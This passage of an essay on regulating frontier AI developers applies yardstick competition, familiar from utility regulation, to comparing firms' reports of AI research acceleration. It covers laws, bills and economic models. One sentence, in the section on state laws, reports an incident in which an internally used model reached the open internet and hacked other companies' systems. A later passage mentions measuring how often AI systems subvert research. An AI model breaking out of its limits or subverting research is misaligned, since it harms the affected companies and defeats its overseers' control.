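# Yardstick competition among frontier AI developers: judging reports of AI research acceleration against those of peers

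## What does it mean to judge an AI developer's report against its rivals'?

Yardstick competition is a form of regulation that sets a firm's reward, price or scrutiny by the performance or reports of comparable firms. It is usually applied to local monopolies, such as water companies, when the regulator cannot easily tell unavoidable costs from wasteful ones. The regulator bases each company's prices on what comparable companies spend. This gives every company a strong reason to cut costs and, according to the Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation's *Yardstick Regulation*, reduces the effect of companies knowing things that regulators do not. The economist Andrei Shleifer developed the standard model in 1985.

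Unlike water companies, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, compete for the same customers and staff. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. But they have information that governments increasingly want and cannot get for themselves, namely how much AI is speeding up the research that produces the next AI. An automation report is any statement a developer makes about this, in public or to an official in confidence. Judging the report against its rivals' means checking whether it fits with what the other developers report, and letting the answer affect how the regulator treats the firm. The economics of doing this to utilities is decades old, but applying it to AI developers is an inference from that work.

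### A number only the developer can see

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why outsiders should want the number. As AI does more of the research, people may understand and control less of it. And if progress speeds up, everyone has less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond. The paper followed a closed workshop in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The participants disagreed widely about how likely the extreme scenarios were, though most accepted that they were possible.

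Developers often use a new model for their own research before they release it, so anyone who studies only released products sees advances late. The office of Rep. George Whitesides says in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the US government has no reliable way to track how fast capabilities inside the labs are accelerating. Public tests have not settled the question. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reports that Anthropic's own benchmarking put its recent Mythos models on a new, higher trendline, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

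A developer also has reasons to distort the number. The Institute for Progress proposes thresholds for automated research that is likely to pose severe risks, with incentives for a developer that crosses one to move resources into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would let a federal agency require limits on how fast capabilities grow, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Under either scheme, a developer that reports a high number could lose part of its lead, so it has a reason to report a lower one. The same developer may be tempted to overstate the number when it is seeking investment, so a regulator can't assume that every error is an underestimate.

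The developer itself may not know the true figure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) describes large gaps in the data on how far AI has automated AI research and development (R&D), and recommends that companies start tracking the extent of this automation. A wrong report may therefore be a deception or an honest mistake, and the regulator cannot tell which from the number alone.

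### Ten times faster at what?

Research acceleration is how many times faster a developer makes AI progress, relative to a stated baseline, because AI does part of the research. It is easy to confuse with other numbers that developers can get more easily. An invented project is the simplest way to show the difference.

The project lasts ten weeks. Staff spend four weeks writing code and then six weeks waiting for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips. Now an AI tool makes the coding ten times faster. The coding takes 0.4 weeks, the experiments still take six, and the whole project takes 6.4. Research therefore runs 10/6.4, or about 1.56, times as fast. If the coding took no time at all, the figure would rise only to 10/6, about 1.67. In general, if coding takes up a share *f* of the time and AI makes it *s* times faster, research runs

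1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

Real labs are more complicated than the formula. If the chips are already in constant use, faster coding may only lengthen the queue for them, and the gain could be close to nothing. But staff with time to spare may choose better experiments and learn more from the same chips. Chan and colleagues think that shortages of computing power could dampen acceleration, but that at least some speed-up seems plausible.

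This developer could truthfully report tenfold faster coding, a 90% saving in coding time, a 36% saving in the length of the project, or research that runs 1.56 times as fast. If AI also typed nearly every line, the developer could add that AI writes almost all of its code, but that share is a poor measure of time saved, since staff may spend hours checking the code. A regulator who compared one developer's "ten" with another's "1.56" might see a wide gap between two labs whose work had sped up by the same amount.

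Benchmark scores are even less direct evidence of research acceleration. They measure what a model can do on set tasks, and Chan and colleagues point out that nobody is sure how directly the scores translate into productivity once a team has to fit the model into its real work. The benchmarks they reviewed also focus on software engineering and cover little of the rest of research, such as deciding which ideas are worth trying.

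Anecdotes are also hard to convert into a figure for research acceleration. One researcher at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe said that on well-chosen tasks AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier developer was using internal tools to generate around a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have made himself. Both are real gains, but how much they speed up research overall depends on what the lab was short of.

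A lab's measured acceleration depends on the baseline as much as on its current speed. Suppose the lab in the example was already running 1.25 times as fast a year ago as it would have with no AI. Its acceleration today is then 1.25 relative to last year, but 1.56 relative to having no AI. A developer that doubles its chips may well progress faster, but only the part of the gain that comes from AI doing the research counts.

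Even the term "AI R&D" has no settled definition. Toner and colleagues use it for work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, and they count any use of AI that speeds up this work as automation. Chan and colleagues also include safety and security research, and they count any use of AI to carry out part of the process. A developer that had automated much of its safety research and little else could honestly report a high degree of automation under the second definition and a low one under the first.

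### What comparison adds

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five developers have agreed on a definition and a baseline. Four report research acceleration of 2.8, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.1, and the fifth reports 1.5. The regulator judges the fifth firm's figure against those of the other four, which are its comparators. Their average, 3.0, is a discriminatory yardstick, meaning a standard computed for each firm from the other firms' figures only. A uniform yardstick is a single standard for all firms, computed from everyone's figures, and here it is 2.7. Including the fifth firm's low figure shrinks its apparent gap from 1.5 to 1.2. A regulator that worries about understatement would do better to exclude each firm's own figure from that firm's yardstick.

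The fifth developer's figure may be lower than its rivals' because it paused training for part of the year. That would be a firm-specific shock, a change that affects only one developer's true figure. Alternatively, the developer may have weaker models, or it may have understated its figure. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right, but it gives the regulator a reason to investigate that developer first.

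Comparison also protects developers from some false alarms. A common shock is a change that moves all developers' true figures together. For example, a new supply of chips shortens the queue for experiments, so fast automated coding speeds up research more at every lab. If all the true figures rise from about 3 to about 4, the yardstick rises too, and the regulator does not mistake the effect of the new chips for something one company did.

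However, comparing the reports only with each other has a serious weakness, because it cannot detect a shared bias, an error or understatement of the same size in every developer's report. If all five developers understate their true figures by 1.0, the gaps between the figures do not change. This can happen without a conspiracy. The developers might all rely on the same flawed staff survey. Or they might fall into tacit coordination, in which firms settle on a jointly profitable pattern of conduct without communicating or agreeing, because modest reports suit them all.

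The analogy with utilities is also limited because an AI regulator cannot observe the outcome it wants to compare. A water regulator can usually read what a company spent in its accounts, even though it cannot see how little the company could have spent. An AI regulator would have to build its yardstick from developers' claims. The remedy would be to tie those claims to things that leave records. Chan and colleagues suggest several: the number of researchers, how the company divides its computing power between uses, and the capital share of research spending (roughly, the fraction spent on machines rather than people). None of these measures research acceleration directly, but they would give a regulator grounds to question a developer that reported no speed-up while moving most of its research budget from salaries to chips.

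### Speed, truthfulness or precautions

When a regulator compares water companies, supplying the same water at a lower cost is better. Faster AI research is not clearly good or bad, so an AI regulator has to decide what it is comparing before deciding how to respond to the result.

A regulator could use the reports to compare how fast developers are moving. An agency with few staff could use this comparison to choose where to send its evaluators and to notice when one developer is pulling ahead of the rest. The comparison seems a poor basis for penalties, though. If the regulator penalises developers that report above-average acceleration, every developer gains by reporting below the average, and one that finds a better method and reports it honestly is punished. If the regulator instead favours faster developers, it encourages them to race.

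How truthfully a developer reports is a separate question from how fast it is. To judge truthfulness, the regulator needs to predict what each developer's figure should be, given its chips, staff and models, and it can base that prediction on peers with similar resources. In the invented case above, the fifth developer's 1.5 might well be accurate if it had far fewer chips than its peers. The figure would be harder to believe if it had the same chips and equally good models. Even then, the sensible response is an audit, because a gap between reports is not evidence of a lie until someone has ruled out more ordinary explanations.

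Or the regulator could compare how well precautions match speed. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. In a hypothetical case, two developers both run at three times the baseline, but staff review 40% of the high-stakes decisions that AI makes during research at one and 10% at the other. Here the regulator can again tell which developer is doing better, because more effective review at the same speed is better. In that respect, this comparison is the closest to how regulators treat utilities. Chan and colleagues propose measures that would inform it, including how researchers spend their time, what AI systems have permission to do, and how often AI systems subvert the research process. Its weakness is that even the most careful developer can be careless if its peers are too. For example, all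 five developers would match the yardstick if each reviewed only 10% of these decisions.

I expect most regulators will want to compare developers' precautions, but will find that they first need to compare how truthful the reports are. A developer that fears a test of its precautions can pass by understating how fast its research is accelerating, which makes thin oversight look proportionate.

### What the law requires in December 2026

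California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

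The California and New York frameworks have to cover models that developers use internally, which is where automated research happens. But the Institute for Progress found that neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated research. Neither would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which a model in internal use reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. According to the think tank, state and federal laws require minimal public disclosure of the metrics that bear on research acceleration. Details may still change as officials implement the state laws, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices will matter for AI governance well beyond the state.

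The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and reports on their riskiest models. These documents cover what a model can do and how the developer manages the risks, not how fast the developer's research is moving. A regulator would also have trouble pooling European and American filings because countries and US states disagree on key definitions and scope, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes.

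According to Hashim and colleagues, the three pending federal bills would all set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They don't mention any requirement in the bills to report an acceleration figure or to compare firms.

- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version, which Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised, would have required periodic confidential reports to the Commerce Department summarising the catastrophic risks of internal use, the Institute for Progress notes. That version applied to any entity that had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Such a threshold could bring in companies too unlike the leaders to serve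 as comparators.
- The MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff, would create a licensing regime, with approval required before a developer releases an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations to do the checking.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. The outline from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also lists safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties.

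The SAFE AI Act comes closest to needing a numerical measure of research acceleration. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require a developer to state limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep to those limits. CAISI probably couldn't enforce them without some estimate of the growth rate. But that rate would not isolate research acceleration, because capabilities can also grow when a developer buys more chips. The same clause would let CAISI limit the inputs to development instead. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

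Two narrower bills come closer to the subject. The AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026 would require a report, but no figures, when an internal model has shown, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Under the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in August, a developer would have to accept questions from officials about how much AI helped build its model before a federal body could agree to test the model ahead of release. Officials could ask for any metric the company already keeps in the ordinary course of business, an estimate of how much AI was used without human review, and the method behind the estimate.

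This is a real step, but two gaps limit its use for comparing developers. It places no obligations on a developer that signs no testing agreement. It also lets each company report whatever metric it already keeps, so one will report coding speed and another the share of its code written by AI. The bill tells officials to assess trends in what AI can do, including in AI research, but it doesn't provide for comparisons between firms.

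Several proposals outside Congress address comparison between developers, but they do not make one developer's treatment depend on another's figures. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework includes comparable transparency reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these reports depend on methods that do not yet exist. The Institute for Progress wants developers to publish company-level data on automation, such as the scale of the tasks they delegate to AI and how often people review the work, so that outside experts can model the trends. It advises against requiring this by law and would reserve legal mandates for information about risk management.

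Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. An aggregate would protect commercial secrets and show the industry's overall direction. But a regulator that received only aggregates could not identify a developer whose report differed markedly from its rivals'.

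## How does comparison with peers replace what a regulator cannot see?

A local monopoly has little reason to keep its costs down, because its customers have no other supplier. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, showed that if the price each firm receives depends on the costs of identical firms elsewhere, every firm will choose the socially efficient amount of cost-cutting. He noted that Medicare, the US health programme for older and disabled people, paid hospitals in a very similar way.

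### Shleifer's model

Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, restate the model for any number of firms. Each firm is the only supplier in its own market. All the markets have the same demand, and all the firms have the same opportunities to lower their marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. A firm lowers it by spending money, for example on new pumps or better management.

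There is an ideal amount to spend. If a firm sells 1,000 units, cutting its marginal cost by a cent saves $10. The firm should make the cut if it costs less than $10, and stop once the next cent would cost more than it saves. In symbols, the ideal point is where

*Q*(*c*) + *F*′(*c*) = 0

Here *c* is marginal cost, *Q*(*c*) is the number of units customers buy when the price equals *c*, and *F*(*c*) is the spending needed to reach *c*. The slope *F*′ is negative because a firm that settles for a higher marginal cost spends less. The regulator wants this outcome, with a price equal to marginal cost, but knows neither *Q* nor *F*. It can see only each firm's marginal cost and how much the firm spent to reach it.

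The scheme has four steps:

1. The regulator announces the rule and commits itself to it.
2. Each firm decides for itself how much to spend on cutting costs.
3. The regulator sets each firm's price at the average marginal cost of the other firms.
4. The regulator pays each firm a lump sum equal to the other firms' average spending on cost reduction.

In an invented example, three water companies have marginal costs of $10, $12 and $14 per unit, and spent $5 million, $4 million and $3 million to reach them. Each may charge the average of its peers' marginal costs, and receives a lump sum equal to the average of what those peers spent. The $10 company may charge $13, so it makes $3 on every unit, and it receives $3.5 million. The $14 company may charge only $11 and loses $3 on every unit, though its lump sum of $4.5 million is more than it spent. Neither company can raise its price by letting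 its own costs rise. Canoy, Hindriks and Vollaard (2000), in *Yardstick competition*, describe this as competition with a "shadow" firm that the regulator builds out of all the others.

The lump sum is necessary because a price equal to marginal cost does not cover the investment. Canoy and colleagues note that a regulator without public money to pay the lump sum may have to base the price on average cost instead. That price covers the investment, but customers pay more than the marginal cost and buy less than the ideal amount.

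The result is a non-cooperative equilibrium, in which each firm does the best it can for itself, given what the others do, without any agreement between them. According to Armstrong and Sappington, the efficient outcome is the only equilibrium in which all firms behave alike.

### Two firms, worked by hand

Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2003), in *Collusion under Yardstick Competition*, built a two-firm version of the model for a laboratory experiment. Their firms cut costs by giving up slack, the benefit managers get from not having to keep costs low, rather than by spending money. Each firm sells *q* = 34 − *p*/2 units at price *p*, and slack is worth *B*(*c*) = 40*c* − *c*² to a firm with marginal cost *c*. The firm's payoff is its profit plus the value of its slack, or (*p* − *c*)*q* + *B*(*c*).

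The efficient cost balances the managers' gain from slack against the customers' loss. If the price equals the cost, then raising the cost slightly takes *q* from customers for each unit of increase, and gives managers *B*′(*c*). The two are equal when

40 − 2*c* = 34 − *c*/2

which gives *c* = 4. The firm then sells 32 units at a price of 4, and its managers enjoy slack worth 144.

Under cost-of-service regulation, the regulator lets each firm charge exactly what its own production costs. The firm then earns zero profit whatever it does, so it has no reason to cut costs and cares only about slack. It chooses a cost of 20, where slack is greatest, and customers pay five times the efficient price.

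A fixed price cap restores that reason, because the firm keeps whatever it saves. If the cap is *k*, the firm sells 34 − *k*/2 units and does best with a cost of 3 + *k*/4, so a cap of 4 produces a cost of 4. But to find that cap, the regulator would have to solve the equation above, which requires both formulas. If it guessed 12, the firm would choose a cost of 6 and make a profit of 6 on every unit. If it guessed 2, the firm would choose a cost of 3.5 and lose 1.5 on every unit.

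The discriminatory yardstick sets each firm's cap equal to the other firm's cost. A firm's own cost does not affect its cap, so it treats the cap as fixed and chooses a cost of 3 plus a quarter of the other firm's cost. Costs of 4 each are the only pair that neither firm wants to change. If both firms start higher, at 20, and take turns responding, the first cuts its cost to 8, the second to 5, the first to 4.25, and so on towards 4. The regulator gets the efficient price without knowing either formula.

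The uniform yardstick gives both firms the same cap, the average of their two costs. When a firm cuts its cost by 1, its own price now falls by a half. It therefore weighs slack against only half of the units it sells:

40 − 2*c* = ½(34 − *c*/2)

This gives a cost of about 13.1, and each firm's payoff is 353. (With these formulas, 13.1 is a firm's best choice whatever the other firm does. Potters and colleagues print a best response that rises very slightly with the other firm's cost, but it leads to the same equilibrium.)

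The three pricing rules give a firm different incentives to cut costs. Suppose both firms have a unit cost of 20 and one considers cutting its cost to 19, which would mean giving up slack worth 1. Under cost-of-service regulation, its price would also fall to 19, leaving it 1 worse off. Under the uniform yardstick, its price would fall to 19.5, leaving it about 11 better off. Under the discriminatory yardstick, its price would stay at 20, so it would earn a profit of 1 on each of 24 units and be 23 better off after subtracting the lost slack.

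In general, the equilibrium cost depends on the weight *w* of a firm's own cost in its own price. If the firms are identical, the same algebra gives a cost of (12 + 68*w*)/(3 + *w*). The table uses this formula to add a case with five firms, roughly the number of frontier developers.

| How the regulator sets the price | Weight of own cost | Cost and price | Units sold | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
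| Firm's own cost | 1 | 20 | 24 | 400 |
| Uniform yardstick, two firms | 1/2 | 13.1 | 27.4 | 353 |
| Uniform yardstick, five firms | 1/5 | 8 | 30 | 256 |
| Discriminatory yardstick | 0 | 4 | 32 | 144 |

A uniform yardstick works better with more firms, but with five firms the cost is still twice the efficient level. The Dutch energy regulator compared both kinds of design in 2001. According to Potters and colleagues, it accepted that leaving out a firm's own performance improves that firm's incentives, but warned that the suppliers as a group could still gain from manipulation. This may be because firms that earn only 144 by competing (last column of the table) have a lot to gain from keeping their costs high together.

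The yardstick also adjusts to common shocks that the regulator doesn't know about. If demand in both markets rises to 37 − *p*/2, cost-cutting saves money on more units, and the efficient cost drops to 2. If the regulator had fixed the price cap at 4, firms would charge 4 for something that cost them 2.5. Under the discriminatory yardstick, both prices would fall to 2 without a new decision by the regulator.

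### When the firms are not alike

Some firms have higher costs for reasons unrelated to bad management. Shleifer extended his mechanism to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe. The regulator estimates what the comparators would have spent in the firm's circumstances and uses that estimate as the yardstick.

Suppose two water companies in flat country have marginal costs of $10 and $12 per unit, and a third, which pumps its water uphill, has a marginal cost of $16. If the regulator caps the third company's price at the simple average of its peers' costs, the company can charge $11. If the regulator knows that pumping uphill adds $3 per unit, it can allow $14. The company still loses $2 on each unit, which the regulator treats as inefficiency. With many companies, the regulator can estimate the effect of hills on cost statistically instead of having to know it in advance.

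The correction assumes that the regulator can see every difference that matters and knows how much each one adds to costs. It will mistake any difference it misses for good or bad management. Armstrong and Sappington say the regulator would need detailed knowledge of the firms' circumstances to get the ideal outcome. If it adjusts badly for those circumstances, some firms could get into financial trouble while others make large unearned profits, and firms may spend the wrong amount on cutting costs.

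It also matters whether a firm can change the characteristic that the regulator adjusts for. A water company can't change how hilly its area is, but if the regulator let companies with old pipes charge higher prices, they would have a reason not to replace those pipes.

### The same idea in pay

Economists had already worked out much of this logic for employees. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen (1981) analysed tournaments, in which a worker's pay depends on rank rather than output. An employer who can tell which of two people sold more does not need to know how much either could have sold. Bengt Holmström (1982) showed that comparison is useful because it reveals information about conditions that workers share. If two salespeople face the same slump, each one's sales help the employer judge the other's effort. If their luck is unrelated, tying one person's pay to the other's sales only adds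 risk. Barry Nalebuff and Joseph Stiglitz (1983) studied how pay based on relative performance adjusts automatically when the work becomes harder or easier for everyone.

Shleifer's model leaves out luck. Armstrong and Sappington explain that when luck affects costs and firms dislike risk, a regulator usually cannot achieve the ideal outcome, because a price that depends entirely on other firms exposes each firm to too much risk. The regulator should still generally give peers' results some weight. An AI regulator would also have to choose how much should depend on one comparison, since a developer's measured acceleration could jump or drop in a single year for reasons nobody controls.

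### What later work found

*A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition* (Sobel 1999) showed that the yardstick is useful only to regulators that care how income is distributed, or for which lump-sum payments are costly because public money is expensive to raise. Any other regulator can pay the firm an amount equal to everything that customers gain from its service, and the firm will then cut costs efficiently for its own sake. This makes the firm very rich, but such a regulator does not mind.

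Sobel also found that the yardstick may discourage investment that would make efficient operation possible, and that it may be best to limit how much the regulator knows. Once a firm has built a treatment plant, it can't take the money back. A regulator that knows the plant's running costs precisely from comparison with the firm's peers may be tempted to allow a price that covers only those costs. If the firm doesn't trust the regulator to allow more than that, it won't build the plant.

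Whether the yardstick discourages investment depends partly on who benefits. Dalen (1998), in *Yardstick Competition and Investment Incentives*, considered a regulator that cannot commit before firms invest. When an investment helps only the firm that makes it, the yardstick gives that firm a stronger incentive to invest than regulating each firm separately would. The incentive is weaker when an investment also lowers other firms' costs because, as Armstrong and Sappington point out, the investor's own price then falls with those costs.

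Other papers study yardstick competition over time. In Shleifer's model each firm makes one decision. *On the optimality of the yardstick regulation* (Bisceglia, Cellini and Grilli, 2019) lets firms invest continuously while the regulator applies the same rule at every moment. If firms commit to their investment plans at the start, the yardstick gives the efficient result throughout when the firms are identical, but only in the long run when their initial costs differ.

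Yardstick competition does not lead to the efficient path if the firms keep watching and reacting to each other. When one firm becomes more efficient, its rival has to charge less and so sells more. The rival then gains more from cutting its own costs, and those cuts lower the price the first firm can charge. Bisceglia and colleagues do not determine whether firms end up investing too much or too little, but they expect yardstick competition to be better than leaving monopolies unregulated. They also give a reason to prefer it to regulating each firm separately. If a regulator can't commit to a schedule of future prices, no rule that ties a firm's price only to its own current efficiency can achieve the ideal outcome over time, even if the regulator knows the technology perfectly.

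Shleifer's rule removes the direct link between a firm's costs and its price, but an indirect link can form through other firms when regulators use past costs, as they often do. Meya (2015), in *Dynamics of yardstick regulation*, shows that a firm can then affect its own future price if its behaviour today changes what its peers do later.

A regulator that deals with one firm year after year often faces the ratchet effect, in which the firm holds back because a good result this year would bring a harder target next year. A regulator could avoid this by credibly promising not to tighten the target, but few can do so. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche (2003), in *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, find that the inability to commit to long-term contracts does not matter when the regulated firms compete to some extent and their private information is correlated. In that case, a firm gains little by hiding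 information that its peers' results would reveal anyway.

The economist Meran notes that Shleifer's paper led to many theoretical developments but relatively few applications, and suggests that one obstacle may be the information the scheme requires. The standard version needs each firm's marginal cost, which is hard to observe, so Meran proposes one that uses only total cost and output. An AI regulator would have much less information than even Meran's version needs.

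### What changes when the firms are AI developers

Canoy and colleagues set four requirements for yardstick competition: a market failure, usually a local monopoly; comparable firms; firms that know things the regulator does not, preferably things that are similar from firm to firm; and results that the regulator can verify well enough to defend in court. Frontier developers clearly have private information, and some of it is probably similar across firms because they use similar chips and methods. The other requirements are harder to meet. None of these economic works discusses AI developers, so applying the model to them is an inference, and the model does not fit them in several respects.

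The biggest difference from comparing water companies is that the regulator would be comparing developers' claims. A water company has to fix its leaks to get its costs below its peers', whereas an AI developer can report less research acceleration than its peers just by writing down a lower number.

Suppose five developers all have a true research acceleration of 3.0. The regulator gives more scrutiny to developers that report more than their peers and less to those that report less, and each 0.1 that a developer takes off its report saves it $1 million. The expected cost of being punished for understating, in millions of dollars, is ten times the square of the understatement. With a discriminatory yardstick, each developer does best by understating by 0.5, so all five report 2.5. Because the reports match, the regulator sees no reason to investigate.

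With a uniform yardstick, each developer would understate by only 0.4, because a lower report would also lower the standard that the regulator judges it against. The discriminatory yardstick was better in the model of costs but is worse here, because it gives a firm a stronger reason to move its number in whichever direction the regulator rewards. That helps when a firm has to improve to move its number, but here it only has to change its report.

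The regulator could instead scrutinise developers that report *less* than their peers. The discriminatory yardstick would then be better again, because it would give a low reporter a stronger reason to raise its figure. But the developer would move its figure towards those of its peers, whether or not theirs were true. Armstrong and Sappington treat comparing reports as a separate problem from comparing performance, with its own methods for making honest reporting worthwhile.

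Shleifer's regulator wants costs to be as low as is worthwhile, whereas an AI regulator may have no preferred level of research acceleration. In the two-firm example, the right cost is 4. The regulator does not know this, but the discriminatory yardstick still leads the firms to that cost because a firm's private gain matches the public's. A firm that cuts its cost by 1 saves roughly 1 on every unit it sells, and customers save the same amount once the price falls to match.

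A developer's profits have no comparable link to the public interest in the speed of its research, because much of the benefit and harm would go to people outside the company. Even if every report were accurate, the average would show how fast the industry is moving, not how fast it should move. Yardstick competition is better suited to judging whether reports are truthful, because each developer's report has a correct figure, though a bias shared across developers would still hide it.

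Rivalry gives developers another reason to understate. The firms in Shleifer's model serve separate markets, so a water company that cuts its costs may lower the price that a company in another region can charge, but it gains nothing from that company's difficulties. AI developers gain when a rival has to spend time and money on regulators. In the example, if one developer lowers its report by 0.4, each rival's yardstick falls by 0.1, which costs each of the four rivals $1 million. If the developer values its rivals' losses at a quarter of their amount, its best understatement rises from 0.5 to about 0.6. Leaving a developer's figure out of its own yardstick doesn't solve this, because the figure is still part of everyone else's.

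Companies face a version of this problem when they decide how to pay executives. *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation* (Aggarwal and Samwick, 1996) analyzes executive pay when firms compete strategically. A manager whose bonus rises when a competitor does badly might start a price war that hurts both companies.

Rivalry can also distort the true figures the regulator wants to compare. If one developer hires a team of researchers away from another, research may speed up at the first and slow down at the second. The gap between their figures then changes by more than either figure does. In the standard model, a firm's efforts do not raise its peers' costs.

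Correcting for differences in chips, staff and internal models would be difficult too. Developers choose these characteristics, unlike hills, so a developer might split its research staff between subsidiaries if that led the regulator to expect less acceleration. There are also too few firms for the usual statistics. With five developers, each one's discriminatory yardstick would have to come from the other four. A regression with three characteristics and a constant has four numbers to estimate. It would normally fit those four reports perfectly, even if one of them was false, so the regulator could not use the fit to judge how far to trust the prediction.

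Developers also follow one another's releases and announcements closely. In this respect they resemble the firms in Bisceglia and colleagues that keep reacting to each other more than those that fix their plans in advance. They may also be slow to share improvements in measurement. A developer that published a better way to measure research acceleration would help its rivals produce more credible figures, which could make its own figures look worse.

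The regulator's tools also differ. Shleifer's regulator adjusts a price and pays a lump sum. A price can change by a cent, can reward a firm as easily as punish it, and requires no inspectors once set. An AI regulator would probably have to use scrutiny, extra duties or, under a licensing law such as the proposed MONITOR Act, the timing of a release. These tools come in large steps and take staff to apply. Scrutiny also can't fall below zero, so a developer that already receives the minimum can't gain more by comparing well with its peers.

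Public bodies pose a similar problem because they cannot keep a profit. Canoy and colleagues suggest that the regulator could link their managers' salaries or jobs to relative performance. If it can't do that, it can publish the comparison and hope that staff care about meeting professional standards. Publication could backfire with AI developers, because a high acceleration figure might impress investors.

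Scrutiny does have one advantage over price, which is that it can give the regulator new information. Lowering a water company's price reveals nothing new about that company, but auditing an AI developer may turn up records that confirm or contradict its reported figure. The regulator can then use the corrected figure as a comparator for the other developers. Each audit would therefore bring the regulator a little closer to the position that Shleifer assumed, in which it observes what firms did instead of relying on their reports.

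## Has peer comparison worked for hospitals, water companies and power networks?

Comparison with peers has usually pushed firms to cut costs, but they have also found ways to look better without improving. *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2015) lists schemes for British water and electricity, Dutch and Spanish energy networks, Japanese railways and Norwegian buses. Several raised efficiency or lowered prices, while others were less successful. The records of four schemes are relevant to AI developers: those for American hospitals, water companies in England and Wales, and electricity networks in Norway and the Netherlands.

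### Medicare's fixed payments

Until 1983, Medicare reimbursed hospitals for the reasonable costs of treating its patients. Since then, it has paid a flat rate for each admission (Tangerås, 2002, *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition*). The rate depends on the patient's diagnostic group and on what hospitals across the country spend on that group.

The payment is roughly a base amount multiplied by a weight for the diagnosis. If the base is $6,000 (an invented figure) and the weight is 1.5, the hospital receives $9,000 whether it spends $8,000 or $10,000. Officials also adjust for local wages and other differences between hospitals. The system now covers about 3,000 hospitals, so one hospital's costs barely affect its own rate. The scheme is only partly a yardstick, because officials recalculate the weights from hospitals' costs but update the base under rules set by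 Congress instead of resetting it to the latest average.

Hospitals responded by sending patients home sooner. The average Medicare stay fell by a quarter between 1980 and 1985, according to research that Tangerås cites. That period starts three years before the reform, so the new payments can't explain all of the fall. Still, the federal government thought the scheme successful enough to extend it to outpatients in 2000.

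The obvious worry was that hospitals would save money by giving worse care. A fixed payment rewards a hospital for spending less on each patient, but also for attracting more patients, which may require good care. Tangerås therefore expected the overall effect on quality to be ambiguous, and a 1991 survey of the research found little direct evidence of a general decline. However, Jacqueline Kosecoff and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, found in 1990 that the share of patients who were medically unstable when they went home rose from 10% to 15%, though the RAND project did not find that more patients died.

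Hospitals could also earn more without changing the treatment. A pneumonia patient might fall into a lower-paying or higher-paying category, depending on which infection and complications the hospital recorded. The physician Donald Simborg warned of this in 1981, before the national scheme began, and called it "DRG creep", after the diagnosis-related groups that determine payment.

In *Medicare upcoding and hospital ownership* (2004), Elaine Silverman and Jonathan Skinner measured upcoding for pneumonia and similar infections. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients billed in the most expensive category rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed non-profit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit. Changes in how sick the patients were seem unlikely to explain such large differences between types of hospital.

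Leemore Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, used a change in Medicare's rules as a cleaner test. In 1988 Medicare stopped using age to sort patients within many diagnoses, which suddenly changed how much more a hospital earned by recording complications. Hospitals moved more patients into the better-paid categories for the diagnoses where this difference had grown most. Dafny found little sign that they also gave those patients more care.

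Some recoding is honest, because hospitals may not bother to record a complication until they gain something by doing so. But even honest recoding distorts comparisons over time. After Medicare introduced finer categories in late 2007, its officials ran the same claims through the old and new classifications. They estimated that changes in documentation and coding had raised payments by 5.4% by 2009, although patients were no sicker. Congress later ordered Medicare to recover $11 billion.

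This was close to a shared bias, and officials found it only because they had the underlying claims and could reclassify them. An AI developer could recode its work just as easily. If an AI agent writes and runs an experiment and an employee approves it with one click, the developer could record the experiment as AI work, human work or a collaboration.

### Water companies and the price of losing a comparator

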